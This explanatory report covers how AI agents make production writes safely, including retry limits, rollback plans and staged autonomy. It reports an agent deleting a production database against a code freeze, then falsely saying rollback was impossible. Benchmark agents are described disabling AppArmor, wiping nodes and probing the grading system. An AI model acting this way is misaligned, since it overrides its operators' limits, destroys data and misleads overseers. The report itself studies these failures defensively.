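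A person has to reconcile a write if the target can't recognize a repeat, no query can link the effect to the attempt, and a repeat could do harm. Jarmak built a small demonstration of the choice between retrying and alerting a person. She killed a worker program after it had asked a code host to merge a change but before it had recorded the merge. On restart, an ordinary version asked for the merge again and reported success. A guarded version asked only once, marked the job as failed and alerted a person, and only this version left an honest record. The demonstration is a single constructed case, so it gives no failure rate.

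The person needs the attempt's identifier, the exact request and the time it was sent. For the lost reboot, an engineer would look for the request in AWS's audit log, check the machine's start time and make sure no reboot was still queued. The engineer would then record the outcome and, if the machine never rebooted, issue a new approval. If the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome should stay unknown, the attempt should still count against the allowance, and any reserved capacity should stay reserved.

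### Waking with old plans and approvals

A long outage can leave many writes in this state at once. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software, failed for almost 24 hours. In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers for Exchange Online, its email service. The servers became unresponsive when planned maintenance, rerouted Teams traffic and the North American peak coincided. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The outage is relevant here because of what customers had to work out afterwards.

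El Cronista reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, and that Exchange Online extended the time it keeps trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours. If an agent had emailed an order to a supplier and assumed that anything undelivered after 24 hours had failed, it would have sent the order again while the original was still in the queue, and the supplier could have received both. The assumption was sound until Microsoft changed the delivery window, and the agent's own records would not have shown that change.

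During the outage, Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector also returned errors for many requests to its mail, calendar and search tools, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. An agent can safely retry a failed search, but an error when sending a message leaves it unclear whether the message went out.

People may also have finished the agent's work by other means. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical hospital whose AI purchasing agent loses its connection just after its order reaches the supplier. A staff member phones and learns that the boxes are on a truck, but the agent's saved state is still "awaiting confirmation". The piece contrasts this with the council of Hamilton, New Zealand, which kept its online counters closed over the weekend after Microsoft had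 begun restoring service, then reopened them one by one after checks.

An agent that wakes after an outage should come back in a similar way:

1. It starts with read access only. The company advances the revocation epoch, so approvals from before the outage no longer work.
2. The broker lists every write without a recorded result, and software or a person settles each one before the agent makes a new write to the same resource.
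3. The agent reads the live system again, along with any record of what people did by hand, and makes a new plan. It doesn't continue the old one from the next step.
4. Each remaining write needs a new approval and a current lease.
5. The broker releases the writes a few at a time and keeps the restart counts from before the outage.

The gradual release protects the recovering system. Waiting traffic immediately swamped Microsoft's restored servers, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Agents all resuming at once would add to a backlog like that.

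Jarmak recommends using a tool's response or an independent reading of the target's state, rather than the agent's own progress notes, as proof that a step was finished.

These rules are excessive for a ten-second crash. If every earlier write has a recorded result, the ordinary checks on expiry, epoch and live state should be enough. The full procedure is for outages long enough for people to have worked around them, or for crashes that leave the outcome of a write unknown.

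Staff must also be able to keep the agent paused while the outage lasts. Eurasia Review points out that if one identity service controls the agent, the override and the backup system, all three can fail together.

### Slower recovery as the price

Restarts and retries are popular because they often work. Netflix was losing about 4% of its cloud-operations deployments to transient failures, even though its software already made some retries. After it moved the deployments to a service that records progress and reissues failed steps, the rate fell to 0.0001%, according to figures from Netflix's engineers that Jarmak reports. The move changed several things at once, including how safely each operation could be repeated, so retries can't explain the whole drop. But faults that disappear on a second try are clearly common, and a strict limit means the on-call engineer has to handle some of them.

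How many restarts to allow depends on how quickly an engineer can respond. Suppose restarts can cure 70% of a service's faults, and each restart cures a curable fault 60% of the time. The first restart then has a 42% chance of working. Each failure makes it more likely that restarts can't cure the fault, so the chance falls to 29% for the second restart, 16% for the third and 8% for the fourth.

If a restart takes two minutes and the engineer takes 20 minutes to respond to a call, another restart is worth trying before calling the engineer only if its chance of success exceeds 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, so the limit should be three. If the engineer takes an hour at night, the threshold drops to about 3%, and a fourth restart becomes worthwhile. These limits assume that a restart does no harm beyond the two-minute delay, which isn't true of the shop with the slow database. They also assume that the agent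 calls the engineer only after its restarts have failed. If it calls after the first failure and keeps restarting within its limit, the engineer is already on the way when the restarts run out.

Limits can also keep a service down after the fault has gone. A program that has reached the longest Kubernetes restart delay may wait up to five minutes to restart after its database recovers. An Erlang system whose top supervisor has exceeded its restart limit stays down until something outside the system restarts it.

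A retry limit that covers too many operations can do more harm. In another of Jarmak's systems, one idempotency record covered both a harmless read and an irreversible change. When the read failed, the system treated the whole job as closed and stopped reporting the unfinished work. The monitoring program relied on the same record, so it stopped reporting that work too. A separate retry limit for the read would have left the change marked as pending.

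## Rollback plans and writes that cannot be undone

Restart and retry limits stop an agent from repeating a harmful write, but they don't repair the damage from the first one. To repair it, the team needs a tested recovery method in place before the write begins. Engineers call almost any such method a "rollback", although the methods differ in what they restore and what they lose.

### Four ways back from one database change

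Suppose an online shop keeps each customer's address in a single text column. At 14:00 an agent runs a migration, a scripted change to the database's structure, that moves the ZIP code into its own column. The script stores ZIP codes as numbers, so 02139 becomes 2139. By the time an engineer notices at 14:30, customers have placed 200 new orders and the warehouse has shipped 30 parcels with faulty labels.

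| Way back | What the team does | What happens to the 200 new orders |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Puts the old column back from a copy made just before the migration | They exist only in the new format, so the team has to convert them. |
| Restore from backup | Replaces the whole database with last night's copy | They disappear, along with everything else since last night. |
| Roll-forward | Changes the new column to text and adds the missing zeros | They stay. |
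| Compensation | Sends replacements for the 30 parcels | They stay, but their ZIP codes are still wrong. |

A rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. Restoring a backup rolls back the whole database, including the parts that were fine. A roll-forward keeps the change and repairs it with a further change. Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect the team can't reverse directly, such as the shipment of a parcel. The shop probably needs both a roll-forward and compensation.

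Databases also have a ROLLBACK command, which cancels a group of changes that the database hasn't yet committed, or made permanent. The script could have used it at 14:00 if it had checked its own output, but by 14:30 the database had already committed the changes.

Rolling forward works here because US ZIP codes have five digits, so a script can restore the missing zeros. If the migration had discarded the codes, the team would need the old copy. Rolling forward also requires someone to write new code during an incident, whereas a rollback returns to a state known to have worked.

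### Sagas and undo for operators

The classic account of compensation is *Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, and it may lock data until it finishes. A transaction that runs for hours can therefore block everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem split such a job into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that each commit separately. Every transaction except the last has a compensating transaction, C. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

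T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Either the whole job finishes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Compensation reverses a step's intended effect but doesn't necessarily restore the exact earlier state. For example, cancelling a seat reservation frees the seat, but it doesn't bring back a traveller who saw a full flight and booked elsewhere.

The last step needs no compensation because the job is complete once it commits. This suggests that an agent that has to create a new database, move traffic to it and delete the old one should do the deletion last, after every step that might fail.

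When an operator restores an old copy of a system, users lose the work they have done since the copy was made. Aaron Brown and David Patterson addressed this problem in *Undo for Operators* (2003) with an email store that recorded what users wanted done, such as delivering a message or moving it to a folder. An operator could rewind the store to a time before a mistake, repair the mistake, and replay the users' requests on the repaired system.

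For the shop, this would mean rewinding to 13:59, correcting the script and replaying the 200 orders, but it would not correct the labels on the 30 parcels. The replayed history may also contradict what people have already seen, as when a repaired filter removes a message that somebody has read. Brown and Patterson's system handled such cases by explaining the change to the user, which is a form of compensation.

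*Skill2Env* (2026) includes a catalogue of test situations for agents, with separate patterns for rebuilding corrupted data from a backup, restoring the state that existed before an interrupted operation, and counteracting effects that have no direct rollback. An agent that can do one of these may still fail at another.

### What a usable plan contains

"Restore from backup if anything goes wrong" isn't a usable plan, because it leaves every difficult decision until the incident. The table shows what the ZIP code migration would need.

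| Part of the plan | For the ZIP code migration |
|---|---|
| Prior state | A copy of the address column, made at 13:55 and stored where the agent can't change it |
| Exact reverse steps | A script that restores the column and converts any newer orders |
| Authority | A recovery role that may run that script, and a named engineer who may use it |
| Trigger | More than 1% of new labels fail the carrier's address check |
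| Time limit | The old addresses must be back within an hour of the trigger |
| Acceptable data loss | No orders, but up to five minutes of address edits |
| Proof | Yesterday's rehearsal on a full-sized copy took 40 minutes and lost no orders |

The parts of the plan depend on each other. If the shop can tolerate an hour of faulty addresses and the reverse script takes 40 minutes, the team has 20 minutes to decide. If the trigger is vague, the team could spend that time discussing whether it has been met. The copy from 13:55 also misses any address that a customer edited between then and 14:00, so the plan accepts the loss of five minutes of edits.

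It is easy to forget that a rollback needs authorization, because the agent was already authorized to make the original write. By 14:30 the agent's single-use approval token has been used, and its lease may have ended. The reverse script needs its own approval, which an engineer can give in advance if the script and its target are fixed. The contract in He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary could accommodate this, since it records both the change and how to undo it.

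A rehearsal should run the reverse steps with the recovery role's real permissions, on a copy as large as production. A team that tests with an administrator's account won't discover that the recovery role can't read the backup.

### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible writes

*UndoBench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures agents' ability to recover separately from their ability to do the task. It labels each workflow reversible, compensatable or irreversible. It classes creating a software release tag as reversible, a schema migration as compensatable, and an urgent page to an engineer as irreversible. The table applies the same three labels to production writes.

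| Write | Class | Way back | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale a service from four copies to six | Reversible | Set it back to four. | A small bill |
| Close a node to new work | Reversible | Reopen it. | Nothing, if the other nodes had room |
| Shorten a load balancer's timeout | Reversible | Restore the old value. | The errors that customers saw |
| Move traffic to a new version | Compensatable | Move it back. | Data that the new version wrote |
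| Change a database's structure | Compensatable | Run a reverse migration. | Newer rows that don't fit the old structure |
| Restart a program | Irreversible | None | Lost connections and anything held only in memory |
| Drop a column without a copy | Irreversible | None | The values are gone. |
| Delete a storage volume | Depends on the provider | Cancel within the grace period. | An outage until then |
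| Delete an encryption key | Irreversible after any waiting period | Cancel during the waiting period. | Unreadable data and backups |
| Open a private database to the internet | Reversible setting, irreversible disclosure | Close the port. | Copies that strangers made |
| Send a message to customers | Irreversible | Send a correction. | People who acted on the first message |

A write's class depends on the setting as well as the command. Dropping a column is compensatable if the team has a good copy of the data, and deleting a volume becomes irreversible when the grace period ends. AWS's key management service requires a wait of seven to 30 days before it deletes a key, because data encrypted under a deleted key cannot be recovered.

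Some irreversible writes are harmless, such as restarting one of several healthy copies or deleting the engineer's scratch disk.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its users' programs. He posted about the experiment publicly as he went. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

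Lemkin had ordered a code freeze and told the agent to do nothing further without his permission, but the agent ran a database command. When asked about it, the agent replied that it had broken the instruction and had "panicked" when its queries returned no results. That explanation deserves as little weight as the PocketOS agent's "confession".

Lemkin then asked about getting the data back. The agent said that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

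Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly within days. He called the deletion unacceptable, and said that the agent had been working in development when it deleted production data. He announced several changes:

- Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, and it was preparing staging environments.
- It was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.
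- It would make the agent search Replit's documentation, because the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents.

Replit's chief executive, Masad, pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from backups with one click. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Masad confirmed the deletion and that the backups existed.

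Separating the databases is the most important change because it removes the agent's access to production during development. A planning mode helps only while the user remains in it. The documentation search may make false claims about rollback rarer, but the agent would still be guessing about any backup the documents don't mention.

The false claim could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned the data, or rebuilt the database over the storage the rollback needed. Wrongly reporting a good backup is at least as dangerous, because it may persuade an engineer to approve a deletion.

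An agent shouldn't judge whether its own write is recoverable, either before or after making it. The broker can look up the newest backup, its age and the date of its last successful test in records that the agent can't edit. After an incident, a person should check those records and try the recovery on a separate copy before accepting that the data is lost.

### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

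*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a research system for repairing faults in cloud services, makes undo part of every repair. It divides the work among four agents. Two detect and diagnose faults and have read-only access. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them by following a fixed procedure rather than relying on a model's judgment.

A repair goes through these steps:

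1. The mitigation agent takes a lock, so that nothing else in STRATUS can write.
2. It records the state of the system and measures how severe the fault is.
3. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS puts the action and the affected object's earlier state on a stack.
4. It measures the severity again.
5. If the system hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the change. Otherwise the undo agent works back through the stack and restores each object.
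6. If the fault remains, the mitigation agent tries a different plan, up to nine more times.

The undo agent works through the stack from the most recent action to the oldest, because the order affects the result. In one example, the mitigation agent deletes a pod and then patches a program called geo twice. The undo agent first restores geo to its state between the two patches, then to its state before both, and finally recreates the pod. If it undid the first patch before the second, geo would end up with the first patch still in place.

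The severity of a state s is a weighted sum:

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, L is the number of unhealthy nodes, and the weights w are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity. In one illustration, a node drain raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps it. In another, the mitigation agent stops a program, installs a bad version and starts it again. The severity goes from 15 to 24 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

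Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value, a property they call transactional no-regression. Reading doesn't change the severity, a repair that STRATUS keeps can't raise it, and reversing a repair returns it to its value before the repair.

The proof explicitly assumes that only one agent writes at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that every plan has a maximum length. To support the second assumption, STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands and that perfect undo remains difficult for a program's own data and for effects on outside systems.

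The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change between repairs. It treats a read as leaving the severity unchanged, but a second disk can fail while the diagnosis agent is reading logs. More accurately, STRATUS's own completed repairs don't raise the measured severity.

The property protects customers less than its name suggests. It covers the states that other agents see between repairs, but customers also experience the state with severity 30. The severity measure also doesn't count lost or corrupted data, so a repair that cleared every alert by emptying a table would pass the severity test, and only the ban on irreversible commands could stop it.

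Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks of simulated cloud faults. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it repaired nine of 13 faults in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the best alternative. In ITBench it repaired 50.0% of 18 faults, against 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. The clearest evidence for undo comes from versions of STRATUS with parts removed:

| Version | AIOpsLab faults repaired | Average time |
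|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying barely helped STRATUS until it also cleaned up after each failed attempt. The comparison covered only 13 problems, but a difference of six between retrying with and without cleanup is hard to dismiss.

The ITBench result is weaker because, in eight problems, STRATUS benefited from injected faults that disappeared when the affected pods restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting pods one by one may not work against a real misconfiguration or hardware defect. Neither benchmark measured how much the failed attempts would have harmed customers.

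### Checking for an inverse or rewinding the agent

POLAR tries to prevent irreversible actions, where STRATUS recovers from failed ones. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, had a person write down in advance how each of an agent's tools could be reversed. Before a call, POLAR searches those entries for a sequence of inverse actions and scores each step:

| Kind of step | Score |
|---|---|
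| Another tool reverses it exactly. | Up to 1 |
| A tool reverses it if a stated condition holds, such as a deadline. | Up to 1, or 0 if the condition fails |
| A tool compensates for it at some cost, such as a cancellation fee. | Between 0 and 1 |
| It uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system. | 0 |

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. A plan with two perfectly reversible steps and one email scores zero because the email scores zero.

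Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked its attempts to return delivered orders 150 times, although a customer may want to return an order.

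The search for inverses may not have caused the airline gains. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of entry except exact inverses. The airline tools had no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every write, yet the score rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 with all entries in place. POLAR also never runs the inverse actions to check whether they work.

The list of inverse operations is the useful part for infrastructure, because a team can review it before an incident. A write with a low reversibility score should go to a person instead of being blocked, since companies sometimes need to delete databases.

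*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point after a mistake. It saves a checkpoint at each of the model's decisions, containing the agent's working context and the files in its workspace. When the agent is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what failed. AgentRewind then restores the context and files together and adds the note.

On MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues built, success rose from 62.2% to 87.8% with GPT-5.4. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. MettleBench's tasks contain many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, so they suit a system with rewind.

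When AgentRewind restored a checkpoint's context but not its files, success on MettleBench fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% of an agent that couldn't rewind. The agent was probably working from an outdated description of the files. A team that resumes a production agent from an old checkpoint could create the same mismatch unless the agent first rereads the live system.

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. It can't undo network requests, such as an API call that deleted a volume. Letting the agent decide when to rewind is safer in the workspace than in production, because the workspace contains nobody else's work.

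STRATUS comes closest to what a production agent needs because it changes a live, though simulated, cluster and measures the result. However, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, notes that the evidence for practices like STRATUS's rule comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### How many agent systems have any rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 of them (6%) described any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data had been corrupted, or what it cost.

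The 27 include three abilities: reverting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on an outside system. Only the last two matter much for production writes, and Ding and colleagues suggest that undoing outside effects is rarer than one would expect from the total. The count is also approximate, because two people who independently labelled a sample agreed on 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback.

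The survey covers research on memory and stored state, not a sample of infrastructure agents, so it can't show that 94% of those agents lack rollback. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and found little. The missing measurements matter more for a company choosing a product, because a vendor can truthfully advertise a rollback feature that nobody has tested under realistic faults.

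### Does a rollback plan make a write safe?

A rollback plan reduces the loss from a bad write, but the remaining loss depends heavily on how reliably the plan works. Suppose a bad migration would cost $2,000,000 without recovery and $10,000 with it. If rollback works 95% of the time, the expected loss from a bad migration is

0.95 × $10,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $109,500

Nearly all of that comes from the 5% of failures. At 99% reliability the figure drops to $29,900. Few teams can demonstrate either level of reliability, because even 20 successful rehearsals in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, and real incidents are less orderly than rehearsals. One rehearsal is still worth doing because it exposes major errors, such as an empty backup.

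Several things can make even a rehearsed rollback fail or do damage.

**Later writes may depend on the first.** The 200 orders placed after the ZIP code migration don't fit the old structure. *DART* (2026) describes a system that selects safe points to which an agent's workflow can return. The paper concludes that saved checkpoints aren't enough when later, completed work relies on the failed step, and that the system also needs a rule for deciding which rollbacks are admissible.

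Engineers can avoid much of this problem with a staged schema change, which keeps the old and new structures side by side:

| Stage | Change | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty ZIP code column. | Remove it. |
| 2 | Make the shop write each new address in both forms. | Stop writing the new form. |
| 3 | Copy the existing ZIP codes across and compare the two forms. | Clear the new column and copy again. |
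| 4 | Make the shop read the new column. | Read the old column again. |
| 5 | After some weeks, stop writing the old form. | Rebuild the missing old values from the new ones. |
| 6 | Remove the old column. | Restore a copy. |

The comparison in stage 3 would have found 2139 where the old column had 02139. Even if the fault had gone unnoticed until stage 4, the 200 new orders would have existed in both forms, and the shop could have switched back without losing any. However, the change takes weeks, and the program does extra work in the meantime. Stage 6 is still hard to reverse, but by then the team has evidence that nothing uses the old column.

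Rollback can't recover data that has already left the system. Closing a database port doesn't retrieve what strangers have copied, and restoring a mail server doesn't unsend an email. A company can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel them, but nobody can recall them after that. The company therefore has to rely on prevention and human approval for any write that can disclose data.

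**One action may destroy both the data and its backups.** PocketOS lost its database and backups in a single deletion. An agent can also make an encrypted backup unreadable if it can delete the key. A live replica, a second copy of the database that follows every change, does not protect against a bad write because it copies that write within seconds.

An independent backup should be in a different account, under different credentials and a different encryption key. No person or system on the agent's write path, including the broker, should be able to delete it. It also has to go back to before the damage began. If a company keeps daily backups for 14 days, and an agent's mistake corrupts a few records a day for three weeks before anyone notices, every remaining backup contains some of the corruption.

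Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour grace period, is a cheaper defence against sudden losses. The delay has to be longer than the company takes to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 18:00 on the Friday before a long weekend, the grace period ends on Sunday evening, before anyone has looked for it. The agent also mustn't have permission to end the delay early.

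A rollback may itself be a dangerous write, because it changes production, often quickly and under pressure. Restoring an old version of a program can bring back a security hole, and restoring old permissions can give access back to somebody who has left. Ding and colleagues describe attacks that exploit an agent's restore to repeat an effect that has already happened or revive authority that was supposed to have lapsed.

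A recovery method can look reliable on reversible work but fail badly once a single step has an outside effect. *Atomix* (2026) compares a system that applies transactions to agents' tool calls with a simpler method that returns to a checkpoint and replays the work from there. On two benchmarks of computer tasks, the simpler method did about as well as the full version of Atomix (53.2% against 57.2% on one, and 37.1% against 37.0% on the other). In a stress test that included an irreversible confirmation, the simpler method sent the confirmation again when it retried, and only 25% of its runs ended cleanly, compared with 65% for the full version.

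A rollback needs its own preflight check against the live system, and safeguards so that replaying work doesn't send any message or payment twice. It should also run under separate authority from the agent that made the mistake. If that agent can also restore backups, it may overwrite the evidence or replace a good database with an old copy. A separate recovery role can have permission to read backups and create new databases from them, but not to overwrite or delete anything. An engineer then compares the restored copy with the damaged database and moves traffic to the restored copy.

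That arrangement is slower, and may be much slower at night. He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary instead lets a rollback proceed without human approval. This is reasonable for restoring a timeout setting or returning a service from six copies to four, where an engineer can approve the exact reverse step along with the original write. It is a poor rule for restoring a database, because the restore can destroy more orders than the fault did.

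## What must be shown before an agent may write unattended

Before a company lets writes run without a person's approval, as He and Yu do for rollbacks, it needs evidence about both the agent and the write path, because the agent may ask for harmful writes and the write path may fail to stop them.

Evidence about the agent comes from repair benchmarks, comparisons of its proposals with what engineers did, and its record on earlier writes. Evidence about the write path comes from tests such as sending an altered approval or shutting down the broker. Neither kind can replace the other. An agent with a perfect record may still run on a machine with a stray key like the one at PocketOS, and then nothing limits the damage from its first mistake. A sound write path will still carry out a harmful write if the policy allows it.

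The same observation can be evidence that access controls work and that the agents cannot be trusted without them. For example, Microsoft's access controls blocked 47 attempts by agents to exceed their privileges.

### Five stages of autonomy

A company can extend an agent's authority in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it needs to move up | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only | Read logs and live settings | Its diagnoses match the engineers' on recent incidents. | It discloses sensitive data. |
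| 2. Proposals | Draft changes for people to make | Engineers use most drafts unchanged, and the write path passes its tests. | A draft would have caused serious harm. |
| 3. Approved writes | Make each write after a person approves it | It has a long clean record on one kind of write, with a rehearsed way back. | It tries to get around a refusal. |
| 4. Bounded unattended writes | Make that kind of write alone, on named targets and within an hourly limit | Its record stays clean without review. | It makes a harmful write, or the company changes its model. |
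| 5. Wider scope | Make the same write on more targets | Each new kind of write starts again at stage 3. | The same events as at stage 4 |

The stages apply to each kind of write separately, so one agent may be at several stages at once. It might restart web servers unattended, need approval to change a firewall, and only propose changes to databases.

How much access an agent loses should depend on what went wrong. If it restarts a healthy server because it misread a health check, it can go back to needing approval for restarts and keep its other permissions. If it uses a credential it found in a file, it should lose all its write access. If the broker accepts an expired approval, every agent should go back to only proposing changes until engineers fix the broker, regardless of its own record. Software can reduce access immediately, but people should decide whether to expand it.

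### What SREGym tested

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 faults in live Kubernetes clusters that ran demonstration services with simulated users. An agent submitted a diagnosis and then tried to repair the fault. A language model graded the diagnosis with a nine-question checklist, and software checked whether the fault was gone and the system healthy. Each agent tried every problem three times in a quiet cluster and three times with brief, unrelated disturbances.

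The table gives success rates without and then with the disturbances. STRATUS is the repair system with undo, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
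| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that older benchmarks lack, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads. With no disturbances in the cluster, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28.2% of attempts on these problems, compared with 60.8% on the 34 problems taken from older benchmarks. When the researchers made a disk return occasional read errors, STRATUS and Claude Code diagnosed an application fault every time and never proposed checking the disk. But Claude Code scored 48.7% on the same 13 problems with the disturbances switched on, so chance probably has a large effect on results from so few problems.

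The repair rate includes many repairs by agents that had misdiagnosed the fault. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of faults but both diagnosed and repaired the fault correctly in only 54.8% of attempts, so about three in ten of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some agents matched a symptom to a familiar remedy, and others corrected themselves when the fault persisted. STRATUS averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. In production, each extra attempt would change a system that customers were using.

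### What InfraBench tested

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent program and model on 12 tasks, giving the agents full administrator rights on real servers, virtual machines and containers. Each combination attempted each task three times, usually with a 30-minute limit per attempt. An attempt earned partial credit for each check it passed, and harder checks counted for more.

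The table shows average scores on five of the tasks for four of the models, followed by each model's overall results.

| | Fable 5 | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a server's power remotely | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repair a degraded disk array | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recover a database from its log | 100% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Set up a Ceph storage cluster | 87% | 28% | 100% | 3% |
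| Reconnect a rebuilt server to its network of data stores | 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Average over all 12 tasks | 89.2% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 45.5% |
| Attempts that passed every check | 77.8% | 75.0% | 63.9% | 36.1% |

Fable 5 had the best average, but it still left something undone in more than a fifth of its attempts. Claude Code averaged 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6, the model it used in SREGym, and 89.2% with Fable 5, so SREGym's results probably understate what newer agents can do.

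Agents were better at restoring a service than at making the repair last, and much worse at cleaning up afterward. Across all 18 combinations, they passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% on whether it survived a restart, and 38.9% on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one of them, a real incident at a university computing centre, the agents almost always restored the service but left it marked as having an open incident.

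### Why a high repair rate doesn't establish safe writing

Some agents in InfraBench did harm while solving their tasks. Gao and colleagues found that some deleted live copies of a database's data or wiped a node to make it rejoin its cluster. Two agents setting up the Ceph cluster switched off AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs can do, across the deployment because an AppArmor profile was blocking them. In 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent at least once opened a damaged database before copying its recovery log. Opening the database first can destroy the data that the repair needs.

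One of the agents that switched off AppArmor, a security control, got full marks for its repair. It was running Opus 4.8, the only model that earned full marks on all three attempts at that task.

An audit of 16,511 recorded commands flagged 27, and 22 of those were attempts to inspect the grading system. The other five cannot be used to estimate the rate of harmful commands, because the audit covered 515 of 648 scheduled attempts, a language model did the judging, and the researchers kept no complete record of the commands it cleared.

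Clark and colleagues measured diagnosis, repair, time and token use, but not the harm an agent does along the way. That harm matters most, and even a perfect count of failed repairs would not measure it. Suppose two agents each repair 90% of faults. When they can't find a repair, the first stops and calls an engineer, while the second deletes the database and creates an empty one. Only the first should have write access, even though their repair rates are the same.

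The benchmarks also tested agents that could write to the system without a broker or approvals. A broker that offered only a few fixed operations would have rejected the command to disable AppArmor. The benchmarks can help a company choose an agent, but the company has to test its own write path.

### How much a clean record proves

A company can also count an agent's writes and see how many did harm. Suppose the agent has made n independent writes with no failures, and its true failure rate is p. The probability of a record this clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

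(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent makes 300 writes and none is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful writes is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. That record is consistent with a rate that would produce about 100 harmful writes in the next 10,000. After 30,000 writes with none harmful, the bound falls to about 0.01%, or one harmful write in the next 10,000.

Whether either record is good enough depends on the write. In the earlier examples, reviewing a restart cost $5, a harmful restart cost $500, and the reviewer caught half of all mistakes. Review is therefore not worthwhile if fewer than 2% of restarts fail, which 150 clean restarts would establish. The threshold for the database deletion was about one in 14,000, which would take about 43,000 clean deletions to establish. A company that deleted one production database a week would need more than 800 years,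 so it can never justify unattended deletion from the agent's record.

Several things make a real record weaker than the formula suggests.

**The writes may not be independent.** If an agent makes 300 restarts during ten incidents and handles every restart in an incident the same way, the record is closer to ten observations than 300, and the bound rises to about 26%.

If the company's monitoring detects only half of all harmful writes, the upper bound on their true rate doubles. At the approved-writes stage, the company must also count harmful requests that the reviewer refused. Otherwise the record includes the effect of a reviewer who won't be there when the agent writes unattended.

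**After a model update, the company's existing record describes how the old model chose its writes, not how the new one will.** The new model may be better on average and still fail on a kind of fault that the old one handled. Before replacing the old model, the company can let the new one make proposals alongside it for a few weeks.

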